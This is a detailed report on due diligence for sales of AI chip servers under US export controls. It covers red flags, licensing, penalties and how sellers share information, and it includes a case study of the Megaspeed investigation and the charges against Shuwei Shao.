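This reply applies to where companies are headquartered and where goods are going, but not to the nationality of directors, staff or individual owners. The seller may need to ask whether a Chinese owner holds the shares for someone else, but it has the same reason to ask an American or German owner. Asking every new buyer for the same ownership chart and proof of funding is fairer, and it also catches fronts whose directors have no visible connection to China.

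## Deciding whether to sell, wait, refuse or report

The last two steps of BIS's guidance cover what a seller should do with an order once it has the buyer's answers. In the fifth step, the seller reviews everything it knows. If the answers explain or justify the red flags, it may go ahead. If they don't, under the sixth step it can either drop the sale or send BIS all the relevant facts, usually in a licence application, and wait.

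### Evidence that closes a red flag

BIS doesn't define how good an explanation has to be. A reasonable test is whether the explanation accounts for the odd fact and whether someone the buyer doesn't control can confirm it.

| Red flag | Evidence that can close it | If the evidence does not come |
|---|---|---|
| New company or new owners | Investors, a lender or a parent company confirm who is behind it | Hold the order |
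| Shared or virtual address | A landlord or data center operator confirms where the company works or will run the servers | Hold the order |
| Unclear ownership | Register extracts and audited accounts lead to the same ultimate parent | Apply for a licence or refuse |
| Too little power or space | The operator confirms capacity for this order | Delay delivery until the hall is ready |
| Order too large for the business | The bank confirms the money and the customers confirm their contracts | Sell only the part that has confirmed funding and users, or refuse |
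| Unclear end user | The end user confirms the order through a contact the seller found itself | Refuse |
| Late change of address | The new site's operator agrees to receive and count the servers | Do not ship to the new site |
| Forged document or false statement | Rarely anything from the same buyer | Refuse and tell BIS |

The buyer's explanations also have to be consistent with each other. A buyer might say it has no data center because construction will take until autumn, and that it needs every server next week because customers are waiting. Either could be true, but if both are, the buyer has nowhere to put the servers when they arrive.

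A forged lease is worse than a missing one because it shows that the buyer was willing to deceive the seller, even if the buyer later replaces it with a genuine-looking document.

### Who decides and what to record

A seller could handle a flagged order in this sequence:

1. Block the order in the shipping system while questions are open.
2. Check whether the declared facts already require a licence. If they do, good answers to the red flags won't remove the requirement.
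3. Send the buyer written questions with a deadline, and confirm the answers with outsiders.
4. Have someone outside the sales team review the whole file.
5. Ship, ship on conditions, apply for a licence, or refuse.

BIS wants responsible senior officials to evaluate what employees know, but lets companies choose those officials. The person who signs off should not earn commission on the order and should be able to stop a sale without a sales director's consent. For a very large order, a second signature from the legal department makes it harder for one executive to push the sale through. In the Supermicro-linked case, a co-founder allegedly worked to get compliance holds lifted, so the file should also show who asked to lift a hold and why.

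Sellers must keep records of transactions covered by the EAR for five years. A useful record lists each red flag, the question asked, who answered, how the seller found that person, and any disagreement among the reviewers. The same record is useful for refused orders, because a buyer may return under a new name with the same telephone number or data center lease.

### Asking BIS for a licence

Applying for a licence makes sense when a buyer seems genuine but the seller can't establish who owns it or what the chips will be used for. Officials can draw on intelligence and earlier end-use checks that sellers can't see. The applicant has to collect documents about the transaction and must not misrepresent or conceal any material fact. If it learns something new after applying, Part 764 of the EAR may require it to tell BIS.

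An executive order gives agencies 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, though some applications take longer. That wait can be expensive for an honest buyer. At a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, a $12.8 million order of 32 eight-chip servers would bring in about $18,000 a day, so a 60-day delay would cost the buyer about $1.1 million in lost rent.

A licence covers only the sale described in the application, so if the named end user is false, the licence doesn't authorise delivery to the real one. Approval is a policy decision as well as a check on the buyer. According to House committee findings reported in *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026), the Commerce Department approved Nvidia's sale of at least 879,000 chips to companies linked to the Chinese military.

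### Staged delivery and contract terms

Splitting an order into batches limits how much a seller can lose if it has misjudged the buyer. Suppose the 32 servers go out in four batches of eight, and each batch leaves only after an engineer has counted and tested every server already delivered. A front that diverts the first batch gets $3.2 million worth of servers instead of $12.8 million. A patient front could install the first three batches and divert everything after the fourth arrives, so the seller still needs to visit after the last delivery.

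Delivering in batches is a small inconvenience to an honest buyer whose data halls open one at a time. It is a bigger inconvenience if the buyer needs all 32 servers to train one model. The seller could then deliver them together and have its own engineers install them.

Besides the right to inspect, the contract can require the buyer to:

- let its data center operator, forwarder and bank answer the seller's questions
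- run location software on the servers
- put the same terms in any resale or lease
- accept cancellation and a refund if a red flag stays unexplained

A shell company may have no assets, so its promise to pay damages is worth little. Terms are easier to enforce when they depend on something the seller still controls, such as the next batch or a supply of spare parts. A guarantee from a parent company with substantial assets also helps.

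### After the servers have shipped

A seller that learns of a likely diversion should stop all work for the customer. The ban on proceeding after a known violation covers repairs and upgrades. BIS also lists, as red flag 23, requests to service items that someone has altered for a more advanced, restricted use. If the seller needs to handle the servers, for example to recover them, it can ask BIS for permission.

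Nvidia argues that denying service to diverted systems also deters smugglers. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* calls diversion "a losing proposition across the board". But smuggled servers sell at a large markup, which suggests that many buyers in China will pay for them even without service.

A company that may have broken the rules can make a voluntary self-disclosure to BIS. Under penalty guidelines that BIS revised in 2024, disclosure roughly halves the starting point for a fine. If the $12.8 million order led to a serious case, the starting point would fall from as much as $25.6 million to at most $12.8 million. BIS can also treat deliberately withholding a significant violation as an aggravating factor. The Justice Department has its own disclosure policy for conduct that may be criminal.

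Employees can report a problem to BIS themselves if their company ignores it. BIS received a tip about Tommy Shad English's company, and another tip started the Singapore investigation. A Treasury programme pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of penalties above $1 million, but it covers sanctions and money-laundering laws, so an export case qualifies only if the same conduct also broke one of those laws. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill in 2025 to create a similar reward for reporting export violations.

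### What each seller can see

Nvidia relies on a "sprawling ecosystem" of distributors, integrators, cloud providers and regional partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*). Each sees a different part of the transaction.

| Party | What it can see | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sales to many server makers, software and support records | The buyer's payments and paperwork |
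| Server maker | Orders through several distributors, serial numbers, warranty claims | The buyer's orders from rival server makers |
| Distributor | The buyer's staff, end-use statement and bank transfers | The buyer's orders from other distributors |
| Freight forwarder | Where the crates go, repacking, changes of route | What the buyer told the seller |
| Data center operator | The tenant's space, power use and deliveries | How many servers the tenant ordered |

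A forwarder that receives new instructions to send crates to Hong Kong may not know that the buyer promised to keep them in Kuala Lumpur. The distributor, which knows about the promise but not the new instructions, can tell the forwarder the declared destination and ask it to report any change.

Companies also pass the job of checking customers to others in the supply chain. Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to audit their customers after the Commerce Department asked it how its chips had reached China, according to OODA Loop's *US prompts Nvidia probe into how chips ended up in China*. Supermicro's co-founder is now accused of helping to defeat such checks. In a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators argued that Nvidia's due diligence duties "cannot be waived or outsourced".

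### When a refused buyer tries someone else

A refusal protects the seller that makes it, but the buyer can try again. Gerut recounts that English and the two men charged with him allegedly tried to buy another 500 servers after compliance controls stopped their first order.

Suppose every seller catches 80 percent of fronts, and each seller's result is independent of the others:

chance that a front finds a seller = 1 − 0.8 ^ number of sellers tried

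If sellers' checks were independent, a front that tries three sellers would succeed 49 percent of the time, and one that tries five would succeed 67 percent of the time. The real figures are probably lower, because sellers use similar checks and a front that fails one is likely to fail the next. Even so, a check that looks strong at one company is much less effective across a market with dozens of distributors.

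Sellers have no public register of refused buyers. The Entity List and Unverified List name only parties BIS has chosen to list. BIS can also write to suppliers privately to warn them about a customer, ask them to watch for certain orders, or require a licence for sales to that customer. Reporting a refused buyer to BIS can help protect other sellers, but only if BIS acts on the report.

Sharing suspicions directly with other sellers is harder. An agreement among competitors not to supply someone can break antitrust law, and a refused buyer might sue for defamation if the suspicion proves wrong. Privacy law may limit what a European seller can pass on about a director. Sellers also don't want to show rivals who their customers are. US banks face similar problems, but section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which does not cover chip sellers, protects banks when they share information about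 suspected money laundering under its rules.

A chip maker can, on its own, make it harder for a front company to switch suppliers by deciding which customers its partners may supply. Nvidia cut its list of approved customers in Asia by more than half in 2026, after visiting data centres, verifying contracts and interviewing end users, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. A front that fails this check can't simply go to another authorised distributor, though it may still find a dealer willing to break the rules. An honest company that Nvidia wrongly leaves off the list has the same difficulty.

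### Penalties and the seller's incentives

Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can fine a violator twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of roughly $375,000, whichever is greater. It can also take away a company's right to export. A wilful violation is a crime and carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials in February 2026, twice the value of the chip-making equipment that the company had illegally shipped to China through a Korean subsidiary. In July 2025, the chip-design company Cadence agreed to pay BIS $95 million, plus fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department, after its employees transferred restricted technology to a Chinese university. According to Gerut, BIS's penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent to China totalled nearly $420 million in the year to May 2026.

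Neither company had sold AI chips to a front. Prosecutors have not charged Lenovo, which supplied Hao Global, or Supermicro. A seller may therefore doubt that it will ever be penalised for being fooled. But a BIS official has said the agency plans larger penalties where red flags were present or due diligence was inadequate, according to the law firm WilmerHale, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say*.

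Suppose a distributor makes a 5 percent profit on the $12.8 million order, or $640,000. The maximum fine, at twice the value of the order, is $25.6 million. Refusing a suspicious order makes financial sense if the chance of that fine is above 2.5 percent. If the likely fine is a tenth of the maximum, the chance of a fine has to be above 25 percent. A salesperson may still want to make the sale, because the commission arrives this quarter and the company would pay any fine years later.

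At the usual markup, a buyer who smuggled the same servers would make $6.4 million to $12.8 million before expenses. If refused, the buyer would lose only the time spent on the application.

### BIS's staff and budget

The threat of a penalty also depends on whether BIS has the staff to build cases. Gerut reports that Congress approved an extra $44 million for the agency's work against illegal technology exports and provided for officers in Taiwan and Finland. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, which would double the export-control workforce. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most investigations take years, so cases that began in 2026 may not produce charges until near the end of the decade.

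More staff will help less if officials block their cases. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports insiders' allegations that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies obstructed investigations, and that department investigators turned to the FBI. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, told Congress in February, before the CBS report, that the US was stepping up its efforts against chip smuggling.

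### Nvidia's position and the cost to honest buyers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted this remark in a June 2026 letter, in which she asked whether Nvidia's audit committee had commissioned any independent evaluation of the company's export compliance (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Dent (2026) writes in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that in October US officials had reportedly highlighted gaps in the company's due diligence.

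Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. That could be true even if Nvidia's checks missed many front companies, because it covers only customers Nvidia suspected. Huang also said that no company could stop smuggling alone, and offered to share information with the government.

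Nvidia now has a board committee for national security and export controls, and its new compliance chief will report to both Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The company will also require young cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying where chips are. Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue its site checks after delivery.

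Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported safeguards against smugglers but worried about vilifying a whole region. Sellers can reduce delays on repeat orders by reusing verified ownership records and site inspections and checking only what has changed. They would still need to count the servers from the last order before shipping the next.

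## The checks applied to Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that rented Nvidia servers to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, is the hardest public case to judge. It leased real data center space, and its business could explain very large orders. Nvidia accepted it as a customer, then stopped selling to it in June 2025. In December 2026 US prosecutors charged a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, with using his own companies as a front to place orders for Megaspeed and customers in China. Megaspeed is not a defendant in that case and has denied wrongdoing.

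### The sequence of events

Most of the US dates below come from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), which confirmed the criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* reports the late 2024 request for records, as Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described it to lawmakers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
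| 2015 | The company starts in Singapore under the name 7Road International |
| 2023 | It separates from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity |
| Late 2024 | US authorities seek records related to Megaspeed |
| February 2025 | Singapore begins its own inquiry. Late in the month, a US server maker allegedly puts a compliance hold on Megaspeed |
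| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers visit the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang |
| October 2025 | The New York Times publishes an investigation of the company |
| 16 November 2026 | The two US departments confirm the criminal investigation |
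| 23 November 2026 | BIS files a rule that adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |
| 8 December 2026 | A court unseals the charges against Shao |

The joint statement gives no result for the June 2025 visit. The visit was probably in Singapore, since Singaporean officers took part, but much of Megaspeed's capacity was in Malaysia. Counting the servers there would have required another visit and the Malaysian government's cooperation. An interview with a chief executive can test a company's account of its owners and funding, but it can't establish where the chips are.

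Accounts of what happened next differ. The two departments say that the Justice Department took the lead after the visit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, cites a New York Times report that Commerce stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) dates the intervention to August 2025 and notes that the newspaper relied largely on unnamed officials. Commerce replied that it had acted "strictly by the book". Both accounts could be partly right, since Commerce could have stopped its own work while the Justice Department continued the case.

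Singapore's inquiry is still open. The day after the Entity List filing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the inquiry would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). If prosecutors there follow the approach they took with Aperia, they may focus on whether anyone lied to a supplier.

### What checkers could see

Nobody saw all of the evidence at once. The last column shows which way each trait pointed when someone could first see it.

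| Trait | What was visible | To whom, and when | What it pointed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Incorporation in 2015 | Anyone with a register extract, from the start | Neither |
| Origin | The former name, and the 2023 separation from a Chinese company | Anyone with the filing history, from 2023 | Neither, until someone confirmed that the separation was real |
| Ownership | No clear ownership structure | Nvidia, when it reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer | A front |
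| Revenue | No revenue to speak of | Nvidia, at the same review | Neither |
| Leadership | Alice Huang as chief executive | Suppliers, and BIS agents by June 2025 | Neither |
| Offices | Vacant premises | Reporters, in November 2026 | Neither, so long after sales had stopped |
| Purchases | Roughly $2 billion of Nvidia hardware | Nvidia as the sales took place, the public later | Neither, without proof of funding |
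| Capacity | 68.4 MW leased in Malaysia | The landlord, and any seller that asked | An honest cloud company |
| Loss of capacity | The landlord's reassignment of the 68.4 MW | The landlord | Neither, until someone located the servers |
| Customers | Alibaba and other Chinese companies | Megaspeed, and any seller it told | An honest cloud company, if it disclosed them |
| Supplier's checks | An alleged failure to pass a server maker's compliance process | The server maker, by late February 2025 | A front |
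| Orders through other companies | Purchases that Shao allegedly arranged | Allegedly two insiders in spring 2025, the public in December 2026 | A front, if prosecutors prove it |

### The separation from 7Road

AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company dates from 2015 and later changed its name from 7Road International. BIS's test for companies formed after October 2022 would therefore not have flagged Megaspeed. But it was a new company when it began to buy AI chips in large numbers, if its age is counted from the 2023 separation. The former name would also have led a checker directly to the Chinese gaming company.

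The date of the separation matters because the headquarters rule took effect in November 2023. From that point, a subsidiary of 7Road would have needed a licence for chips that an independent Singaporean company could receive in Malaysia without one.

This gave Megaspeed's owners a strong reason to leave 7Road, whether the sale was real or a sham. An honest owner who wanted to build a cloud business would also want to cut a tie that could end the company's supply of chips. To tell the two apart, a seller could have asked for the share-transfer agreement, proof of the price and the name of the account that paid it. It could also have asked whether 7Road had a right to buy the shares back, and whether any 7Road managers still approved Megaspeed's spending.

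Teter told a House committee that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its lack of a clear ownership structure raised serious concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a prospective customer, according to *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (Reuters, 2026).

The missing revenue is easier to excuse than the unclear ownership. A cloud company has little to rent out before its first servers arrive, so nearly every honest one starts with no revenue. But even a new company should be able to say who owns it. If Nvidia carried out its review after November 2023, the need for a licence also depended on who owned Megaspeed.

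Inquisitr, citing the Associated Press, reports that the December indictment refers several times to an "Owner-1" who appears to match Alice Huang's description. The indictment does not name her or allege that she did anything wrong. If one private individual owned Megaspeed outright, it had no corporate parent, and the owner's nationality would not have triggered the headquarters rule. A seller would still have needed to know where the owner got the money for orders of this size and whether anyone else gave the instructions.

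Megaspeed also shows the danger of relying on a score. The illustrative figures in the section on weighing red flags start from a base rate of 2 percent. With those figures, a recent change of control, treated like recent incorporation, doubles the odds of a front, and a confirmed data center cuts the odds by about nine tenths. If unclear ownership is six times as common among fronts as among honest buyers, the chance that the company is a front is about 2.5 percent, barely above the base rate. A seller that shipped because of that low score would still not know whether it needed a licence.

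### Leadership and offices

Alice Huang was Megaspeed's chief executive when BIS agents interviewed her in June 2025. By November 2026 AsiaOne described her as a former executive, while CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* called her one of the company's leaders. A seller can buy a current register extract to check whether someone is still a director, but it would still have to ask who runs the business, because a person can give up a directorship and keep control.

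CBS reported on 11 November 2026 that Megaspeed had vacant offices and an unusual global footprint, and said these raise the question of whether the company is a front for the Chinese government. Empty offices would have been a useful sign in 2023 or 2024, when suppliers were deciding whether to sell to Megaspeed. By the time the report appeared, Nvidia had been refusing to supply the company for 17 months. An honest cloud company that could no longer buy chips might also have let its staff go and given up its offices.

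A cloud company needs little office space because its servers are elsewhere, so a supplier would have learned less from visiting Megaspeed's offices than from visiting the data halls in Malaysia.

Short sellers have also made claims about Megaspeed. They profit if Nvidia's shares fall, so a checker should treat their reports as leads and rely only on the filings, leases or shipping records it can confirm for itself.

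### $2 billion of chips and 68.4 megawatts

Press reports put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia hardware at roughly $2 billion. An eight-chip H100 server was priced at about $280,000 in the Earthmade case, so $2 billion would buy about 7,100 servers. If every chip were rented all year at $3 an hour, the servers would bring in about $1.5 billion before power and other costs. A company with signed contracts from customers as large as Alibaba could plausibly have borrowed against that income.

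A seller would have needed to see the contracts and learn who was lending the money. Prosecutors now allege that Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers. If they are right, asking where the money came from could have revealed the link, or forced someone to invent a different lender whom the seller could then have called. BIS's lists don't mention payment by an unrelated company, so a seller that followed them item by item might never have asked.

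The power figures also fit the orders fairly well. With networking and storage, 7,100 H100 servers would need about 81 MW. The 68.4 MW that Megaspeed leased in Malaysia could have run about 6,000, roughly 84 percent of them. Megaspeed may have spent some of the $2 billion on network equipment or more expensive chips, or used other sites, so the difference is too small to mean much. If the 68.4 MW also had to power the cooling system, it could have run fewer servers.

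Megaspeed looked like an honest cloud company on this test. But the site was almost seven times the size at which BIS asks for extra scrutiny of who will use the chips, and Megaspeed's known customers included Chinese companies.

The landlord later reassigned the 68.4 MW. This could have an ordinary explanation, such as a tenant falling behind on rent or giving up space it can't fill. If the reassignment came after June 2025, Nvidia's refusal to sell could have left Megaspeed with halls it no longer needed.

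After the change, a seller would still have needed to check again where the servers were. If they had been in the halls, the landlord's entry logs should show when they left and who took them. If they had never arrived, the seller would have to find out where they had gone instead. Electricity meter readings would help the seller tell which had happened. A steady load of 5 MW, for example, would mean that only about 440 H100 servers had been running in space leased for 6,000.

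A seller would learn that data center capacity had been reassigned only if someone told it. Megaspeed could have shown a genuine lease and a truthful letter from the landlord, and both would have gone out of date once the capacity was reassigned. A contract requiring the buyer and the data center operator to report any loss of capacity would address this more reliably than examining the lease more closely.

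### Renting chips and shipping them to China

People who call Megaspeed a front may mean that it sent chips to China, that it hid a Chinese parent company, or that it let Chinese companies use its chips over the internet. US law treated these activities very differently while Megaspeed was buying chips.

| Conduct | October 2022 to November 2023 | November 2023 to 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
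|---|---|---|---|
| Sending controlled chips to China without a licence | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Buying chips for use in Malaysia, with no Chinese parent | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed, unless the exclusion for US-owned recipients applies |
| Buying chips for use in Malaysia, with a concealed Chinese parent | No licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
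| Renting computing power in Malaysia to a Chinese company | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Licence needed above the computing-power limit |

Renting was only "generally" lawful because of the restrictions on work for military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.

A lawful business of this kind would therefore have shared many of Megaspeed's suspicious traits. A company set up to rent chips to Chinese customers might well have Chinese founders, Chinese-speaking staff and one or two very large Chinese clients. It would buy far more chips than Singapore or Malaysia could use. These traits help distinguish Megaspeed from a cloud company that serves local hospitals and banks, but they do little to show whether its chips stayed in Malaysia.

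An inspector who found a particular server switched on in its rack could have ruled out smuggling for that server. But finding every server in place would not have ruled out a concealed parent company, because a search for one has to trace money and instructions. Megaspeed would have had no need to hide its rental business, so if it was honest, it could have given Nvidia a list of its Chinese customers and the number of chips each one used. An evasive answer to a request for that list would have been better evidence against Megaspeed than the customers' nationality.

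The November 2026 rule limits the computing power that a data center may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. The 68.4 MW could have supported more than 60 times that limit. The rule does not make earlier rentals illegal, so evidence that Alibaba used Megaspeed's chips in 2024 is not evidence of a violation.

### Nvidia's decision to stop selling

Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) also reports that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. This was a month after investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and at least five months after the first request that Teter described.

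A request for records is a sign that investigators have found something worth pursuing, though it does not forbid further sales and officials often ask about companies that turn out to be innocent. A careful supplier would pause new shipments, reopen the customer's file and ask the investigators whether they object to further sales. Megaspeed's file already showed an unclear ownership structure, so even a vague government inquiry would have been a good reason to check the ownership again.

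The joint statement does not give Nvidia's reason for the halt. Nvidia might have found new evidence, or might simply have decided not to supply a company under investigation. Another seller that heard about the halt should therefore have asked why before treating the halt as separate evidence against Megaspeed.

Reuters reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). The relationship matters for customer checks because employees may hesitate to question a buyer who is close to their chief executive, even if he never mentions the order. A company can reduce this risk by requiring anyone with a personal tie to a customer to disclose it and stay out of decisions about that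 customer. Nvidia's new compliance chief will also report to the board, so staff can raise concerns without going through Huang.

### The charges against Shuwei Shao

Prosecutors added Shao to the case they had brought in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says Shao coordinated shipments of Nvidia chips to China and used his companies to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Some of those customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military.

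Each of the three men faces one count of conspiring to violate export law, one of conspiring to smuggle goods and one of conspiring to defraud the United States. Scribner puts the combined maximum sentence at 30 years. Shao is a fugitive. No court has yet ruled on the allegations about Megaspeed.

According to Inquisitr's summary of the indictment, Liaw allegedly kept working with Shao to obtain servers for Megaspeed after the server maker put its compliance hold on the company in late February 2025. Prosecutors say that Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the broker who later pleaded guilty, told Liaw that the compliance checks had kept Megaspeed from becoming a customer, and that Liaw responded by asking Sun to place Shao's order for over 1,000 servers through a company in Japan. They say Liaw wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

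If that account is true, the server maker's compliance staff judged Megaspeed correctly, but the scheme avoided their decision by putting another company's name on the order. The staff then had to start their checks again on a company in Japan, a country that attracts less suspicion. Japan is in Country Group A:1, and BIS recommends its extra due diligence especially for customers outside that group. Japan is also not one of the five countries that BIS added to the licence requirement in November 2026, so a Japanese company with no Chinese parent can still buy controlled chips without a licence.

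The ordinary checks would still have made the purchase harder for the Japanese company. A thousand eight-chip H100 servers need about 11 MW with networking and storage, so the company would have had to show that it had a large enough data hall or name a customer that did. Its bank could have confirmed whether the company was spending its own money. If it had claimed to be a reseller, the server maker could have asked for the next buyer's name. A truthful answer would have been Megaspeed, which was already on hold.

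How well these checks work depends on who reads the answers. Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the server maker, and according to prosecutors he already knew who the real buyer was. The company could have protected itself by having compliance staff find the Japanese firm's contact details and question it without going through Liaw or the broker. It could also have compared new orders with recently refused ones. An order for more than 1,000 servers from an unfamiliar buyer, soon after a hold on a customer that wanted a similar number, would have warranted further checks.

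Shao's other businesses would have been an even clearer warning, because prosecutors say that one of them develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. A seller might have found that company by tracing a buyer's ownership to Shao and then searching for his other companies. The seller would have been much less likely to find it if the order named only the Japanese company and Shao held no shares in that company.

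The indictment also quotes a message from July 2025, a month after Nvidia's halt, in which Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly. At $400,000 each, the servers would have cost about $100 million. Inquisitr's summary of the message does not mention Megaspeed, so the message is weaker evidence about that company than the text about the Japanese order.

When Epoch AI estimated the scale of smuggling, it treated its two largest cases, the allegations about Supermicro servers and about Megaspeed, as separate. Prosecutors now allege that the two are connected. If some of the same servers appear in both, Epoch AI counted them twice.

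### Finding Megaspeed on the Entity List

A search of the Entity List would not have found Megaspeed before 23 November 2026, about 21 months after the server maker's alleged hold and 17 months after Nvidia's. In those months a distributor could have searched every government list, found nothing and taken the order.

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains that the seven companies now need a licence for anything covered by the EAR, and that officials will presume that applications should be denied. The stated reason is a significant risk that the companies are, or will become, involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS does not have to find that a diversion took place, and it did not state in the rule that one did. A listing is therefore weaker evidence of past smuggling than a conviction, although it restricts sales immediately.

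A search for the name "Megaspeed" finds only three of the seven companies: Megaspeed International in Singapore, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). The other four are MSFusion, Speedmatrix, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata. The rule also lists 7Road International as an alias of the Singaporean and Thai companies, so a seller with old records should search for that name too.

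PT Megaspeed International is listed under Malaysia, although "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company. A seller whose software filters the list by country could miss the company, so the search should cover all countries.

A Megaspeed subsidiary that is not among the seven is not automatically restricted, because BIS has suspended the 50 percent affiliates rule. Approving a sale to one without advice from BIS would still be unwise, because the servers could end up with its listed parent.

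### Megaspeed's and Nvidia's replies

Megaspeed says it cooperated with the US inspections and takes export controls seriously, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance practices. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) adds that the company welcomes appropriate scrutiny. Megaspeed has also described itself as a "legitimate and lawful business".

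The census could produce good evidence if the law firm gets the serial numbers from the manufacturers, looks for each machine, switches on a random sample and publishes how many machines it can't find. Megaspeed is paying for the work, so outsiders will need to see the method as well as the result. A count made in late 2026 can't show where a server was in 2024, but a machine running in Malaysia now probably hasn't been sold to anyone in China.

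Inquisitr reports that Jensen Huang told lawmakers in December that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of whether Megaspeed and its affiliates had done so. Nvidia has also said it located substantially all of Megaspeed's chips.

That statement and the indictment could both be true. Nvidia can look for chips that its records link to Megaspeed, and the law firm can count those that Megaspeed admits it owns. Prosecutors allege that Shao concealed Megaspeed's part in his orders, so Nvidia and the law firm could both have missed those servers. An investigator would have to start with the orders from Shao's companies and the Japanese firm, get the serial numbers from the server maker and trace each machine.
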